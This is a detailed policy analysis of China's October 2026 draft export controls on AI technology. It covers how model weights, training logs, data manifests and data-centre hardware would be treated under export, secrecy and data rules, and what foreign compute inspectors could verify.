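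According to ChinaTalk, four Chinese models had crossed 2 trillion parameters by late October: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so more will follow. ChinaTalk points out that laboratories could instead design models to stay just under the limit.

The ranking test would cover some of those. A model meets the test if "mainstream" testing organisations or large platforms, Chinese or foreign, place it in the world's top 10 for overall performance, specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often differ. A fairly small model could need a licence because it did well on one narrow list. Akin notes that the test uses a model's rank at the time of export, so weights that need a licence this month might not need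 one next year if newer models have overtaken them.

Two exclusions cover models trained on important data. The first applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the data did not substantially improve core research capability in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model's output does not reproduce the data. If officials measured the share in tokens, a developer training on 15 trillion tokens could include up to 15 billion tokens of important data. The second exclusion applies if the important data are lawfully public. Neither exclusion helps a developer whose model also meets one of the size or ranking tests.

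These two data entries would apply even if the training data never left China. Using the data in training would be enough for them to apply, so the ministries would not have to decide whether the weights are themselves important data. Both entries refer to models provided as a service after training, so read literally, they exclude a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. It is hard to see why the drafters would have wanted that.

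### Using, deploying and publishing a model

The commerce ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A spokesperson applied it to several common arrangements in answers published by Xinhua:

- Foreign customers may use a restricted model through an app, a website, online software or an API (an interface through which programs send requests to a model) without an export licence.
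- The same goes for lightweight versions that run on a phone or computer, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight".
- Installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad is an export and needs a licence, which can be automatic if the Chinese company owns the cloud service.

*全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规 (2025)*, a law-firm article from before the draft, suggested that remote calls to an algorithm might count as a technology export. The API exclusion removes that doubt. Once the draft takes effect, an inspector abroad could send a restricted model thousands of test questions without its developer having to apply for a licence. The answers would help show what the model can do, but they would not prove that the API was running the weights the developer had declared.

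The exclusion applies only to the export catalogue. Anything else that passes through the service, such as technical documents or important data, needs its own assessment. The ministry's answer also refers only to restricted models, so it does not clearly allow foreigners to query a model whose export is banned.

Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt. A developer publishing a restricted model for the first time would still need a licence, but the ministry promises an automatic one, issued more or less on filing. Akin cautions that the ministry has not released all the details of these arrangements.

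A developer could get an automatic licence to release its weights publicly, but the ministry's list of cases eligible for easier licensing does not include sharing them confidentially with an inspectorate for verification. The closest item on the list is participation in international standard-setting. The ministry has also promised easier exports for joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding countries. Officials are evidently willing to ease exports for an international arrangement, and could do the same for inspections.

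An ordinary licence takes longer. The developer applies to the provincial commerce department before signing a contract, the science authorities review the technology, and the developer applies for the licence itself after signing. Companies have rarely used this procedure. An existing entry on personalised recommendation algorithms seems to cover many internet companies, but the 2025 article reports that few had applied under it, and the authorities publish no record of decisions. The catalogue's wording may therefore be a poor guide to enforcement. The same article suggests that a company's prominence can influence whether officials review its exports, and officials would find it hard to overlook a leading laboratory sending weights to foreign inspectors.

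### Does a licence show that weights are not state secrets?

The draft gives reason to think that frontier weights are not state secrets by default. Only a limited group of people may know a state secret, but the draft would let developers of the largest models publish their weights openly online under an automatic licence. The drafters probably would not have allowed this if they had considered such weights secret as a class.

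The argument is stronger because the science ministry co-wrote the draft and also helps write the secrecy catalog for science and technology. If that unpublished catalog covered frontier weights in general, the ministry would be proposing automatic permission to publish state secrets.

Export law and secrecy law can both apply to the same file, so a licence requirement would not stop an authority from classifying a particular model. Export rules already overlap with one another. The announcement that introduced the 2023 catalogue, which Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department reproduces, also places any dual-use technology on the list under the separate export-control regime.

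The registration form may support this objection. ChinaTalk reports that exporters fill in the technology's "secrecy grade" on the form. The announcement lists only the form's main items, which don't include a grade, and refers readers to the annex for the rest, so this point depends on ChinaTalk's reading. If ChinaTalk is right, officials think that some of the listed technologies could be classified. But they probably don't regard all of them as secret, because they would then have little reason to ask for the grade.

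So the objection shows that weights under licence can be state secrets, but not that size or a high ranking alone makes them secret. The proposed bans are weaker evidence of whether weights are secret, because a ban on exporting models trained on core data would make sense whether or not those models were classified.

Officials' discussions before the draft provide some further evidence. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), citing a Reuters report from July, reports that officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Leaking a state secret is already an offence, so officials would have had less need for a new one if they had considered advanced models secret, though they may simply have wanted another way to prosecute. The discussions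 also suggest that the present position could become stricter.

### What officials have allowed and stopped

Official tolerance of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, supports the same conclusion as the draft. Moonshot AI uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, while the commerce ministry was discussing limits on advanced models with developers. Earlier that month, Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, argued in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the government had the power to block open releases. He inferred from its restraint that officials did not think the security risks were serious enough to justify a block. The continued releases are good evidence that officials did not regard those weights as state secrets, but weaker evidence of how they view weights that a laboratory has kept private.

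Cheung and Wang see the tolerance as deliberate policy. Open weights let outside developers improve Chinese models while Chinese companies are short of computing power, and they give Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their chips for. They also let government and military users run models offline on classified data. A senior engineer at Zhipu told them that publishing weights has little effect on national security, because few outsiders can run such large models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. This argument would be weaker if a Chinese model took the lead.

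Some Chinese scholars want tiered controls on AI technology. At a May roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers register basic open-source technology with regulators and that frontier technology go through export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed. The October draft partly resembles his middle tier, but its automatic licences for publication are much more lenient than a full security assessment. None of these proposals is a rule on state secrets.

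Developers have become somewhat more cautious since the draft appeared. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. The draft is one plausible cause, but Alibaba had already withheld the weights of some top models, apparently for commercial reasons, and American developers had also been restricting access to their most cyber-capable systems.

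The blocked sale of Manus suggests that the government can keep AI technology under Chinese control without first classifying it, since the reported grounds were investment and security review. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The commerce ministry examined the deal, and then a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, resulted in its reversal. In ChinaTalk's view, the draft would bring similar deals under export licensing, because the registration duty already covers changes of control.

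Officials also worry about what AI staff know. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. This is weak evidence about how China would treat weights, because researchers can disclose plans and methods without sharing the weights themselves. But it suggests that even if the government let inspectors query a model, it might object to interviews with the people who trained it.

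### Five cases

The table applies these findings to five sets of weights. It assumes that the ministries adopt the draft unchanged.

| Weights | State secret? | Important or core data? | Export treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, published | No | Almost certainly not | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max, if withheld | Probably not | Possibly important | Licence |
| Private checkpoint above 10^26 FLOP | Probably not, but easier to justify classifying | Quite possibly important | Licence |
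| Model trained on core data | Unclear | Possibly core | Ban, if provided as a service |
| Military fine-tune under a classified contract | Probably | Outside the data rules if secret | Ban or licence, besides the secrecy rules |

Kimi K3 would meet the size test, but its weights are already public, so the exemption covers them and officials cannot classify them. Inspectors can download them without permission. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers who publish weights usually keep their training data and code private. The exemption does not cover what Moonshot kept private, so an unpublished checkpoint or source code from the same project could still need a licence.

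Alibaba's **Qwen3.8-Max** also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is less certain that its weights are entirely private. Bloomberg reported a flagship release without weights but did not give the version, and ChinaTalk lists the similarly named Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B as a separate model. If Alibaba had published that model and the two shared weights, the exemption would presumably cover them.

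If the weights are private, Alibaba would need a licence to send them to an inspectorate abroad. Nothing public suggests that anyone has classified them as state secrets. Alibaba is based in Hangzhou, so Beijing's local data-export list, which mentions "foundation model data", would not normally apply to it. A regulator could still notify Alibaba that the weights were important data, and the company would then need a security assessment as well as the licence.

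**An unreleased checkpoint above 10^26 FLOP.** Suppose a private laboratory has trained a model with five times as much computation as the largest known Chinese run and has told nobody outside the company how well it performs. Under the draft, the checkpoint is restricted technology. The checkpoint is probably not a state secret if the laboratory has no classified task and has received no notice.

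This is also the civilian case in which an official would have the best grounds for classification. The checkpoint is not public, few people know its contents, and its loss could damage China's international competitiveness, which is one of the harms in the 2015 rules on technology secrets. Applying for an export licence would also alert the science authorities to the checkpoint. A laboratory that had never dealt with the secrecy system could become subject to it by trying to cooperate with an inspection, so it would want the government to settle the checkpoint's status before it applied.

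Remote testing would avoid most of this. The laboratory could set up a private API for inspectors. The API should fall under the same exclusion as a commercial service, although the ministry's examples all concern ordinary products.

If a power company trained a model on core data about the national grid and offered it to other grid operators, the draft would ban the model's export altogether. The 0.1% exclusion applies only to the entry on important data, so even a small amount of core data might trigger the ban. The company could not avoid the ban by keeping ownership of the weights or promising confidentiality, because there is no licence to apply for.

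Training on core data does not by itself make the model a state secret. But if the grid records included matters already classified as state secrets, the rules on derivative classification could also apply to the model. An inspector abroad could not safely assume that remote questions were allowed. The two ministries could write an exception for inspections into the final catalogue, but the company could not create one by contract.

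The air-defence model in the previous section, a military fine-tune, is probably a state secret. The draft would also ban its export if it is a high-performance agent. 聯合新聞網's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* gives the Chinese wording of that ban, which covers agents "specially or mainly" for defence and other highly sensitive uses. The ban would probably not cover a general office assistant that some military staff used. Even if the air-defence model were declassified, the ministries would still have to lift the ban before it could be exported.

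An unclassified military model could still need a licence. If a contractor fine-tuned Kimi K3 into a translation tool using only public text, the original weights would remain exempt, but the new weights might not, because they would contain more than 2 trillion parameters, many of them changed and unpublished. If the contractor instead stored its changes in a small adapter, the adapter would be far below the size threshold, but an official might still treat it as core technology of a model above the threshold. The draft's reported wording does not clearly rule that out.

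## How training-run records would be treated

Training-run records include checkpoints and source code, so the proposed export licences for large models would cover some of their contents. Much of the rest is far less sensitive. A total of chip-hours is of little help to anyone trying to build a model, and at least one leading Chinese developer has published its total. But under both the secrecy rules and the data rules, a file takes the grade of its most sensitive part. If a developer submitted its records as one folder, officials would probably treat the totals as strictly as the code.

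### The records field by field

The table below assumes a private laboratory with no classified task, marking or notice, so none of its records are likely to be state secrets. It also assumes that the ministries adopt the draft export catalogue unchanged. Some of the fields need explaining:

- A scheduler log shows which job ran on which chips, and when.
- A loss curve tracks the model's prediction error as training goes on.
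- A data manifest lists the datasets that went into the model, with their sources and sizes.
- The cluster layout covers how the chips connect and how the developer divided the model among them.

| Field | Likely category | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Trade secret at most | One number, which outsiders can often estimate | High |
| Chip-hours | Trade secret at most | One number, with little technical content | High |
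| Start and end dates | Trade secret at most | Little commercial value once the model is out | High |
| Scheduler logs | Trade secret; possibly important data | They list every job, including failed experiments and other customers' work | Medium |
| Power readings | Trade secret, often the data-centre operator's; possibly important data | Detailed readings show when a site is busy and how busy it is | Low |
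| Loss curves | Trade secret; possibly important data | They are experimental results | Medium |
| Checkpoints | Export-controlled if the model meets a size or ranking test; possibly important data | The draft catalogue names key checkpoints | Fairly high |
| Data manifest | Trade secret; possibly important or core data | It may describe sensitive datasets | Low |
| Source code | Export-controlled if the model meets a size or ranking test; possibly important data | The draft catalogue names underlying source code | Fairly high |
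| Cluster layout | Trade secret; important data if the site runs critical information infrastructure | Network layouts could help an attacker | Medium |
| Staff identities | Personal information, under separate rules | Names identify people | High |

Every row is an inference from the texts in earlier sections.

The classification of several rows depends on how much detail the inspector wants. A data centre's total electricity use for a month reveals little. Readings taken every second could show when a run crashed, when it saved a checkpoint and perhaps how the developer scheduled the work. A regulator could reasonably treat the monthly figure as general data and the per-second readings as important data.

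Scheduler logs record the jobs a cluster ran, which is why inspectors would want them and developers would withhold them. To rule out an undeclared run, an inspector has to see what else the cluster was doing. That includes the developer's failed experiments and, on a rented cluster, the jobs of other companies, whose trade-secret protection the developer can't waive.

Staff names are legally simpler, because a training team of a few hundred people is far below the thresholds for personal information in Beijing's data-export list. The government may still object, since it reportedly worries about what AI researchers might reveal abroad, but an inspector could usually use job titles or numbers instead.

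### What Chinese developers already publish

DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of a training run in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours. It put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said it never had to roll the run back to an earlier checkpoint.

Developers using Chinese chips have published similar facts. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend chips at 30.0% of their peak speed. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), on a smaller Huawei model, gives the exact settings for dividing the work among chips. These settings imply that each copy of the model occupied 40 chips, but they do not include the number of copies, which is needed to calculate the size of the cluster.

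*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) is probably the most telling disclosure about official attitudes. Its team came from Huawei and China Telecom, a state-owned company that presumably knows the secrecy rules well. The report describes training a model of more than a trillion parameters on 8,192 Ascend devices and explains how engineers found and fixed numerical errors. This is good evidence that officials do not treat the size of a training cluster as secret in itself. It is weaker evidence about records an inspector might choose, because the companies decided what to publish and could leave out anything sensitive.

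Published accounts of training may also be getting less detailed. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases on 24 kinds of information about pretraining (the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text). ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both authors then checked every score. The first three DeepSeek releases in the study each scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Alibaba's Qwen models went from 5 to 3 and back to 5.

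Commercial competition could account for most of the decline in DeepSeek's scores, and Chinese secrecy law is not a convincing explanation. Scores for Microsoft's Phi models also fell, from 9 to 3 over three releases. Islam and Zaman caution that a lower score does not show that a developer deliberately withheld anything.

Their results by topic are more useful here. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the standard for reporting how much data the developer used, but only 5 met it for how the developer acquired the data, and none met it for the mix of subjects in the data. Only 2 of all 41 releases met the full standard for reporting the computation used in the final training run, although some others gave chip-hours without enough explanation. Developers in several countries evidently guard their data sources more closely than the size of their datasets, which supports treating the manifest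 separately from the totals.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3's totals

DeepSeek's figures allow a simple check without any logs. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The estimate from the previous section gives:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The reported 2.788 million chip-hours are about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Dividing the total number of operations by this figure gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

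The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same rated speed in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the H100's rated speed as 989.4 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about 33% of their rated speed.

The 2.788 million hours include some later stages of training that the 14.8 trillion tokens do not. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours for pretraining alone, and using that figure raises the result slightly, to about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 35%. The factor of six also omits some of the arithmetic, but the main omitted part in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was about 2% of the total, too little to matter here.

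A more serious complication is that DeepSeek did much of the work in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip's rated speed is about twice as high. The same run would have reached only about 17% of that speed. An inspector and a developer would have to agree on which rated speed to use before they compared figures.

DeepSeek's figure, a third of the rated speed, is well within the range for other developers. Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3.1 model, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Huawei reported 30.0%, and the Beam developers averaged 18% on newer Nvidia chips. If DeepSeek had reported only half of its pretraining hours, its chips would have appeared to run at about 69% of their rated speed, which should have made an inspector suspicious.

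The check would miss smaller lies and some large ones. A developer whose chips ran at 20% of their rated speed could hide half its chip-hours and appear to have reached a respectable 40%. It could also halve both its reported tokens and its reported hours, leaving the ratio unchanged. An inspector could confirm the number of parameters from DeepSeek's published weights, but not the number of training tokens. DeepSeek also excluded earlier research and smaller experiments from its total, so even an accurate figure for the final run understates the computation that went into the model.

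An inspector could therefore use two published totals to catch a careless or extreme misstatement, but not to confirm that a declaration is complete. To confirm that, the inspector would need evidence beyond the developer's own summary, such as power readings, or logs the developer had cryptographically committed to before anyone asked to see them.

DeepSeek's 2026 models allow only half of the check. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about three times the V3 total but less than a tenth of the draft catalogue's 10^26 FLOP threshold. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

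DeepSeek's V3 report includes a table of chip-hours in its introduction. The V4 report's introduction has no such table, and its description of the training set-up covers tokens, batch sizes and learning rates in detail but omits the hours and number of chips. Outsiders therefore can't compare the two models' total chip-hours from these passages.

### What developers file with regulators

The registration duty that began in October 2026 gives the commerce ministry some information about exports, but apparently none about training runs. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must state on the form the recipient, the technology code, the user and end use, and the secrecy grade. Exporters without a contract must also explain the circumstances.

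Licensing would probably change this. An official deciding whether a model meets the 10^26 FLOP test would need to know the total compute used to train it, and the developer is the obvious source. The ministries have not explained how they would check the developer's figure, but they might well have to do the same calculations as a foreign inspector.

Article 19 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services lets regulators who inspect a provider require it to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The state can therefore already legally demand much of the information in a data manifest, at least for models that serve the public in China.

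### What full logs would reveal

A Chinese official could accept that releasing a training run's totals is harmless and still refuse to release the logs behind them. The totals leave out most of what the engineers learned during the run, and a competitor would find those lessons more useful than the totals.

Liu and colleagues describe one such lesson. Before a large run on thousands of devices, the training error diverged between two hardware platforms. The engineers gave both platforms the same model, data and settings, and found that the first calculations matched but the corrections to the weights did not. They eventually traced the fault to the software, which was inconsistently applying weight decay, a setting that stops a model's weights from growing too large. The paper covers the method and this one fault, but the complete logs could contain every fault the team found, along with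 the settings that finally worked.

DeepSeek's engineers had similar trouble with V4, whose training error sometimes jumped suddenly. Going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped the jumps only temporarily. The engineers published two techniques that kept training stable, but admitted that they did not fully understand why these worked. A foreign laboratory with the full loss curves and settings might work out the reason, or at least avoid months of trial and error.

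Chinese developers have also had to work around limits on their hardware. DeepSeek wrote its own software for moving data between H800s so that the chips could keep calculating while they exchanged results. Logs from a Huawei cluster could show how often its chips fail, how much speed the cluster loses as it grows and which faults remain unsolved. This information would help American officials decide which chips to keep from China. Raw records are also probably less flattering than developers' public claims, so a chip supplier has a commercial reason to keep the logs private.

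Even a plain training record, such as a loss curve with timestamps, can reveal roughly how many chips a developer used. *Dion3* (2026) estimated how long one training step of Moonshot's Kimi K2 would take, using its 32 billion active parameters, a batch of 67 million tokens and an assumed cluster of 2,048 H100s. An inspector could reverse the calculation to estimate the number of chips from the step time. Each step requires 6 × 32 billion × 67 million, or about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. If a loss curve showed a step every 20 seconds, the cluster would be performing about 6.4 × 10^17 operations per second. At DeepSeek-V3's speed per chip, that would take about 1,900 chips.

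A loss curve with timestamps can reveal the approximate size of a cluster even if the developer never hands over a chip inventory. Officials could therefore object to the curve's release under the rule on combined data. The developer could avoid most of this problem by plotting loss against step number and leaving out the timestamps.

Most of the interests in keeping training records confidential are commercial, and a developer could waive them. The state's interest is strongest where the logs contain source code, checkpoints or training techniques that the draft catalogue would restrict. It is also fairly strong for experimental results from a leading model, because effects on China's technological competitiveness are a factor under the national data standard. The case against disclosure is persuasive for full logs, but it gives officials little reason to withhold total FLOP, chip-hours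 or dates. If an inspectorate demanded everything at once, officials could more easily refuse the totals too.

### What a data manifest could expose

DeepSeek has publicly described the V4 training data only in very general terms, listing mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with particular attention to scientific papers and technical reports. A manifest would name the actual collections, which could show that a developer had bought records from a hospital group, copied books without permission or trained on the answers of a competitor's model. Developers in any country would be reluctant to show such a manifest to an inspector, whatever their secrecy laws.

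In China the manifest might also show that the developer had used important or core data. A regulator could grade the manifest lower than the data itself, since it lists only dataset names and sizes. But a foreign government could learn from an entry naming a power company's grid records that the records existed, roughly how large they were and who else had a copy. Under the national standard's test for derived data, a regulator could decide either way.

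Developers may need a manifest for their own government in any case. Without a reliable list of the data it had used, a developer could hardly prove that it was under the draft catalogue's 0.1% limit on important data.

A developer that had used core data would have a stronger incentive to leave it off the manifest, because listing it would provide the best evidence for applying the draft's export ban. A foreign inspector who saw only the manifest would not know that anything was missing.

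## How chip inventories and data-centre hardware would be treated

An AI data centre is much harder to hide than a dataset, which a developer can leave off a manifest without anyone noticing. Chinese authorities and companies already publish a good deal about these data centres, but they become more guarded as the information gets closer to identifying a particular site, owner or chip.

| Information | What China publishes | What it usually withholds |
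|---|---|---|
| National total | AI computing capacity, number of very large clusters | Number of chips by maker and model |
| A firm's total | Capacity of state-owned telecoms companies, spending plans | Chip counts at most private developers |
| Site-by-site counts | Names, cities and headline capacity of showcase centres | A full list with owners, addresses and chip types |
| Technical detail of a cluster | Research papers, product specifications | Complete network layouts, failure records, scheduling software |

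### From the national total to a single site

The industry ministry reports national computing capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a speed of 10^18 floating-point operations per second, whereas the FLOP figures for training runs count total operations. At the end of June 2025 the ministry counted 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at 16-bit precision, and 10.85 million standard racks in data centres of all kinds. By early 2026 its figure for AI capacity was more than 1,590 EFLOPS, and it counted 42 clusters with at least 10,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations). More complete counting may explain part of this rapid rise.

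An inspector could not work out the number of chips from this total, because the number depends on how fast each chip is. Reaching 1,590 EFLOPS would take about 1.6 million chips at 10^15 operations per second each, the speed in the first section's example, or about 4.8 million at a third of that speed.

Some companies also publish their totals. China Mobile reported 29.2 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2024, and China Telecom reported 35. Both are state-owned, so their reports are good evidence that officials do not regard a company's total as inherently secret. Private developers usually disclose less. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, but an inspector could not determine from a spending plan how many chips the company has.

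Local governments and operators like to advertise individual sites. More than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning an AI computing centre by March 2023, according to *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a paper from MERICS, a German research institute on China. When China Mobile opened a centre in Hohhot in 2024, it announced about 20,000 accelerators and a capacity of 6.7 EFLOPS, and said that more than 85% of the chips were Chinese. Dividing the capacity by the number of accelerators gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each one, a third of an H100's rated speed. Anyone could therefore estimate the quality of the chips in a large state-owned cluster from its publicity. Officials evidently accepted this for a showcase, but they might not for every site.

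### Government registers and monitoring

Chinese regulators know more about data centres than they publish. Companies need a telecoms licence to run a commercial data centre, and the authorities review the energy use of large projects before construction. The state planning agency also launched a programme in 2021 to pool computing resources across the country.

MERICS describes one part of this programme, the China Computing Net, which the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab leads with Huawei. It links computing centres that use different kinds of chips and is supposed to supply computing power like a public utility. Software that assigns jobs across such centres needs data on which chips each centre has and how busy they are.

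In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers and connect public computing capacity nationwide by 2028. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the planning agency was assessing data-centre projects across the country, after a building boom had left many of them underused.

An inspectorate could save a lot of work by starting with these records. But the records seem to focus on public capacity and capacity for sale, so a developer's private cluster could be missing from them. The ministry that holds a register could also treat it as a work secret.

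### The withdrawal from the TOP500

Chinese supercomputer operators have already stopped disclosing some facts about their hardware, apparently without any public ruling that those facts were secret. The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. Operators can choose whether to submit their results from Linpack, a test that times how long a machine takes to solve a very large system of linear equations. An entry normally gives the machine's location, maker, processors and number of cores (the units that do the calculations), so it resembles a small hardware declaration.

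Chinese operators used to submit many systems to the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. The Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, took first place in June 2016 with Chinese-designed processors and a speed of 93 petaflops (0.093 EFLOPS) on the Linpack benchmark. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, so its results are not comparable with the ministry's AI figures. In November 2019 China had 228 of the 500 systems, more than any other country.

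But China's largest new machines did not appear on the list. In October 2021 The Next Platform, a computing news site, reported that two of them, a new Sunway system in Wuxi and Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, had each exceeded 1 EFLOPS on Linpack that March. Neither operator submitted a result, and in June 2022 an American machine, Frontier, became the first on the list to pass 1 EFLOPS. As newer machines displaced the older Chinese ones, the number of Chinese machines on the list fell to 47 by June 2025.

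Chinese scientists still published some of the details the operators had withheld from the ranking. In November 2021 a team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on the new Sunway machine. The team reported using about 42 million cores and reaching 4.4 exaflops with lower-precision numbers. China's own annual ranking also continued. The top system in the 2023 edition ran at about 488 petaflops, but the list did not name its site or manufacturer.

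No Chinese authority appears to have explained the withdrawal. Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's compilers, has linked it to tensions with the United States, and the timing supports this. The US government blocked the supply of Intel processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015. In June 2019 it put Sugon, a leading manufacturer, on its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021, a month after the reported tests. Claiming a world record would have drawn attention to an operator's suppliers, including the factory that made the processors.

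Sanctions are a less convincing explanation for the fall in the total number of Chinese entries. Many of the 228 systems were fairly ordinary servers at internet companies, and manufacturers had submitted them partly for publicity. The manufacturers may have lost interest in doing so.

The withdrawal is weak evidence that hardware facts are state secrets. If the new Sunway machine's core count had been a state secret, its users probably could not have published it in an international paper. More likely, Chinese institutions decided case by case what was prudent to disclose. They could do the same with chip inventories, and might refuse to give an inspectorate a number that no law protects.

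### Rules that could protect hardware facts

A site's legal position changes considerably if the authorities designate it as critical information infrastructure. Under State Council regulations in force since September 2021, the regulator for each sector decides which systems qualify. It considers how important a system is to the sector's core business, how much harm the system's failure would cause and how far other sectors depend on it. The regulator then notifies the operator and the public security ministry. It does not have to publish its decision, so an inspector might not know that a site had been designated.

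The regulations cover sectors including telecommunications, energy, finance and the defence industry. A computing centre that runs a bank's payment system or a city's government cloud could easily qualify for designation, while a cluster that only trains chatbots is less likely to. Designation would make a detailed hardware list more likely to count as important data. It would also restrict on-site inspections, because nobody may probe a designated system for vulnerabilities, or do anything else that might endanger its security, without authorisation. Inspectors should still be able to read the labels on servers, but an operator could more plausibly object if they wanted to plug a measuring device into the network.

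China's surveying rules affect how inspectors record where the chips are. Foreigners need approval from the natural resources ministry and the military authorities before they survey or map anything in China, and they must work with a Chinese partner. Taking precise satellite-navigation readings at every data centre might count as surveying. Chinese public maps also use a coordinate system that shifts positions by up to several hundred metres.

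Surveying is one of the few fields with a public secrecy catalog. The 2020 edition is concerned mainly with accurate data over large areas, such as detailed aerial images that cover more than 25 square kilometres outside military zones. The coordinates of one commercial building would not meet that test, though a precise national map of computing centres might attract more attention. Inspectors could avoid most of the difficulty by using street addresses or site codes. (For a data centre inside a military zone, even the address could be secret.)

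Export law is more relevant to a cluster's technical details. According to the announcement published by Xinhua, computing clusters are one of the four AI groups in the October 2026 draft catalogue. The draft entries cover scheduling technology and interconnect technology (the high-speed links between chips or servers) for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, describes these links and the design of AI chips as part of the physical foundation that the draft is meant to protect.

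Nanfengchuang's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a magazine article on the draft, reports that chips and clusters are listed only among the technologies that would need a licence, not among the proposed bans. ChinaTalk groups both with the controls that seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property rather than state security. On that reading, their inclusion in the draft is rather weak evidence that officials regard large clusters as state secrets.

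The entries would not cover an ordinary chip inventory. The controls do not apply to products made with the listed technologies, according to the commerce ministry's answers, which the Chinese technology news site ITHome reproduced in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). If the draft does not restrict the chips, it would be odd to read it as restricting a list of them. An inspector who learned that a site had 12,000 Huawei chips would still not know how to make them work together. A competitor could learn that from the scheduler's source code or a full network design, and the operator would probably need a licence to send either abroad.

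Companies have already published part of this technology. At a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 chips into one system (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). One such system is below the draft's threshold of 10,000 accelerators, but two linked together would exceed it. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would open the specifications of UnifiedBus, the protocol that connects the chips. Anything it has published should fall under the draft's public-domain exemption, unlike its unpublished engineering work.

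### Sanctions and other motives for secrecy

Chinese operators have reasons to keep inventories private even where the law would let them disclose. The most obvious is that an inventory could identify American chips that reached China despite US export controls. Many Nvidia chips in China arrived lawfully, before the controls or in versions allowed at the time. But the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia processors had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules. An inventory with serial numbers could help American investigators trace such chips to the distributor who sold them.

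Chinese companies also use restricted chips abroad. Graylin and colleagues report, based on conversations at the Shanghai conference, that developers still train frontier Chinese models largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware, which they access through offshore partners. This account is anecdotal, but if it is broadly right, an inventory of chips inside China would miss much of the computing power used to train the leading Chinese models.

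A US rule has made these arrangements more sensitive since 19 November 2026. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's note, explains that suppliers may need a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing access. TPP, or total processing performance, multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the number format in bits. For an H100:

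989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with the same rated speed, so a cluster of that size abroad would be well above the threshold. Data centres that already provide this much access must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. AnJie Broad warns that data centres that continue without a licence could face fines, lose their supplies or be added to the Entity List. A training log that named the data centre might therefore expose its operator as well as the developer.

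An American promise not to use inspection findings in sanctions cases would remove part of this motive, but Chinese companies might not believe it. People at the Shanghai conference told Graylin they doubted the United States would honour agreements.

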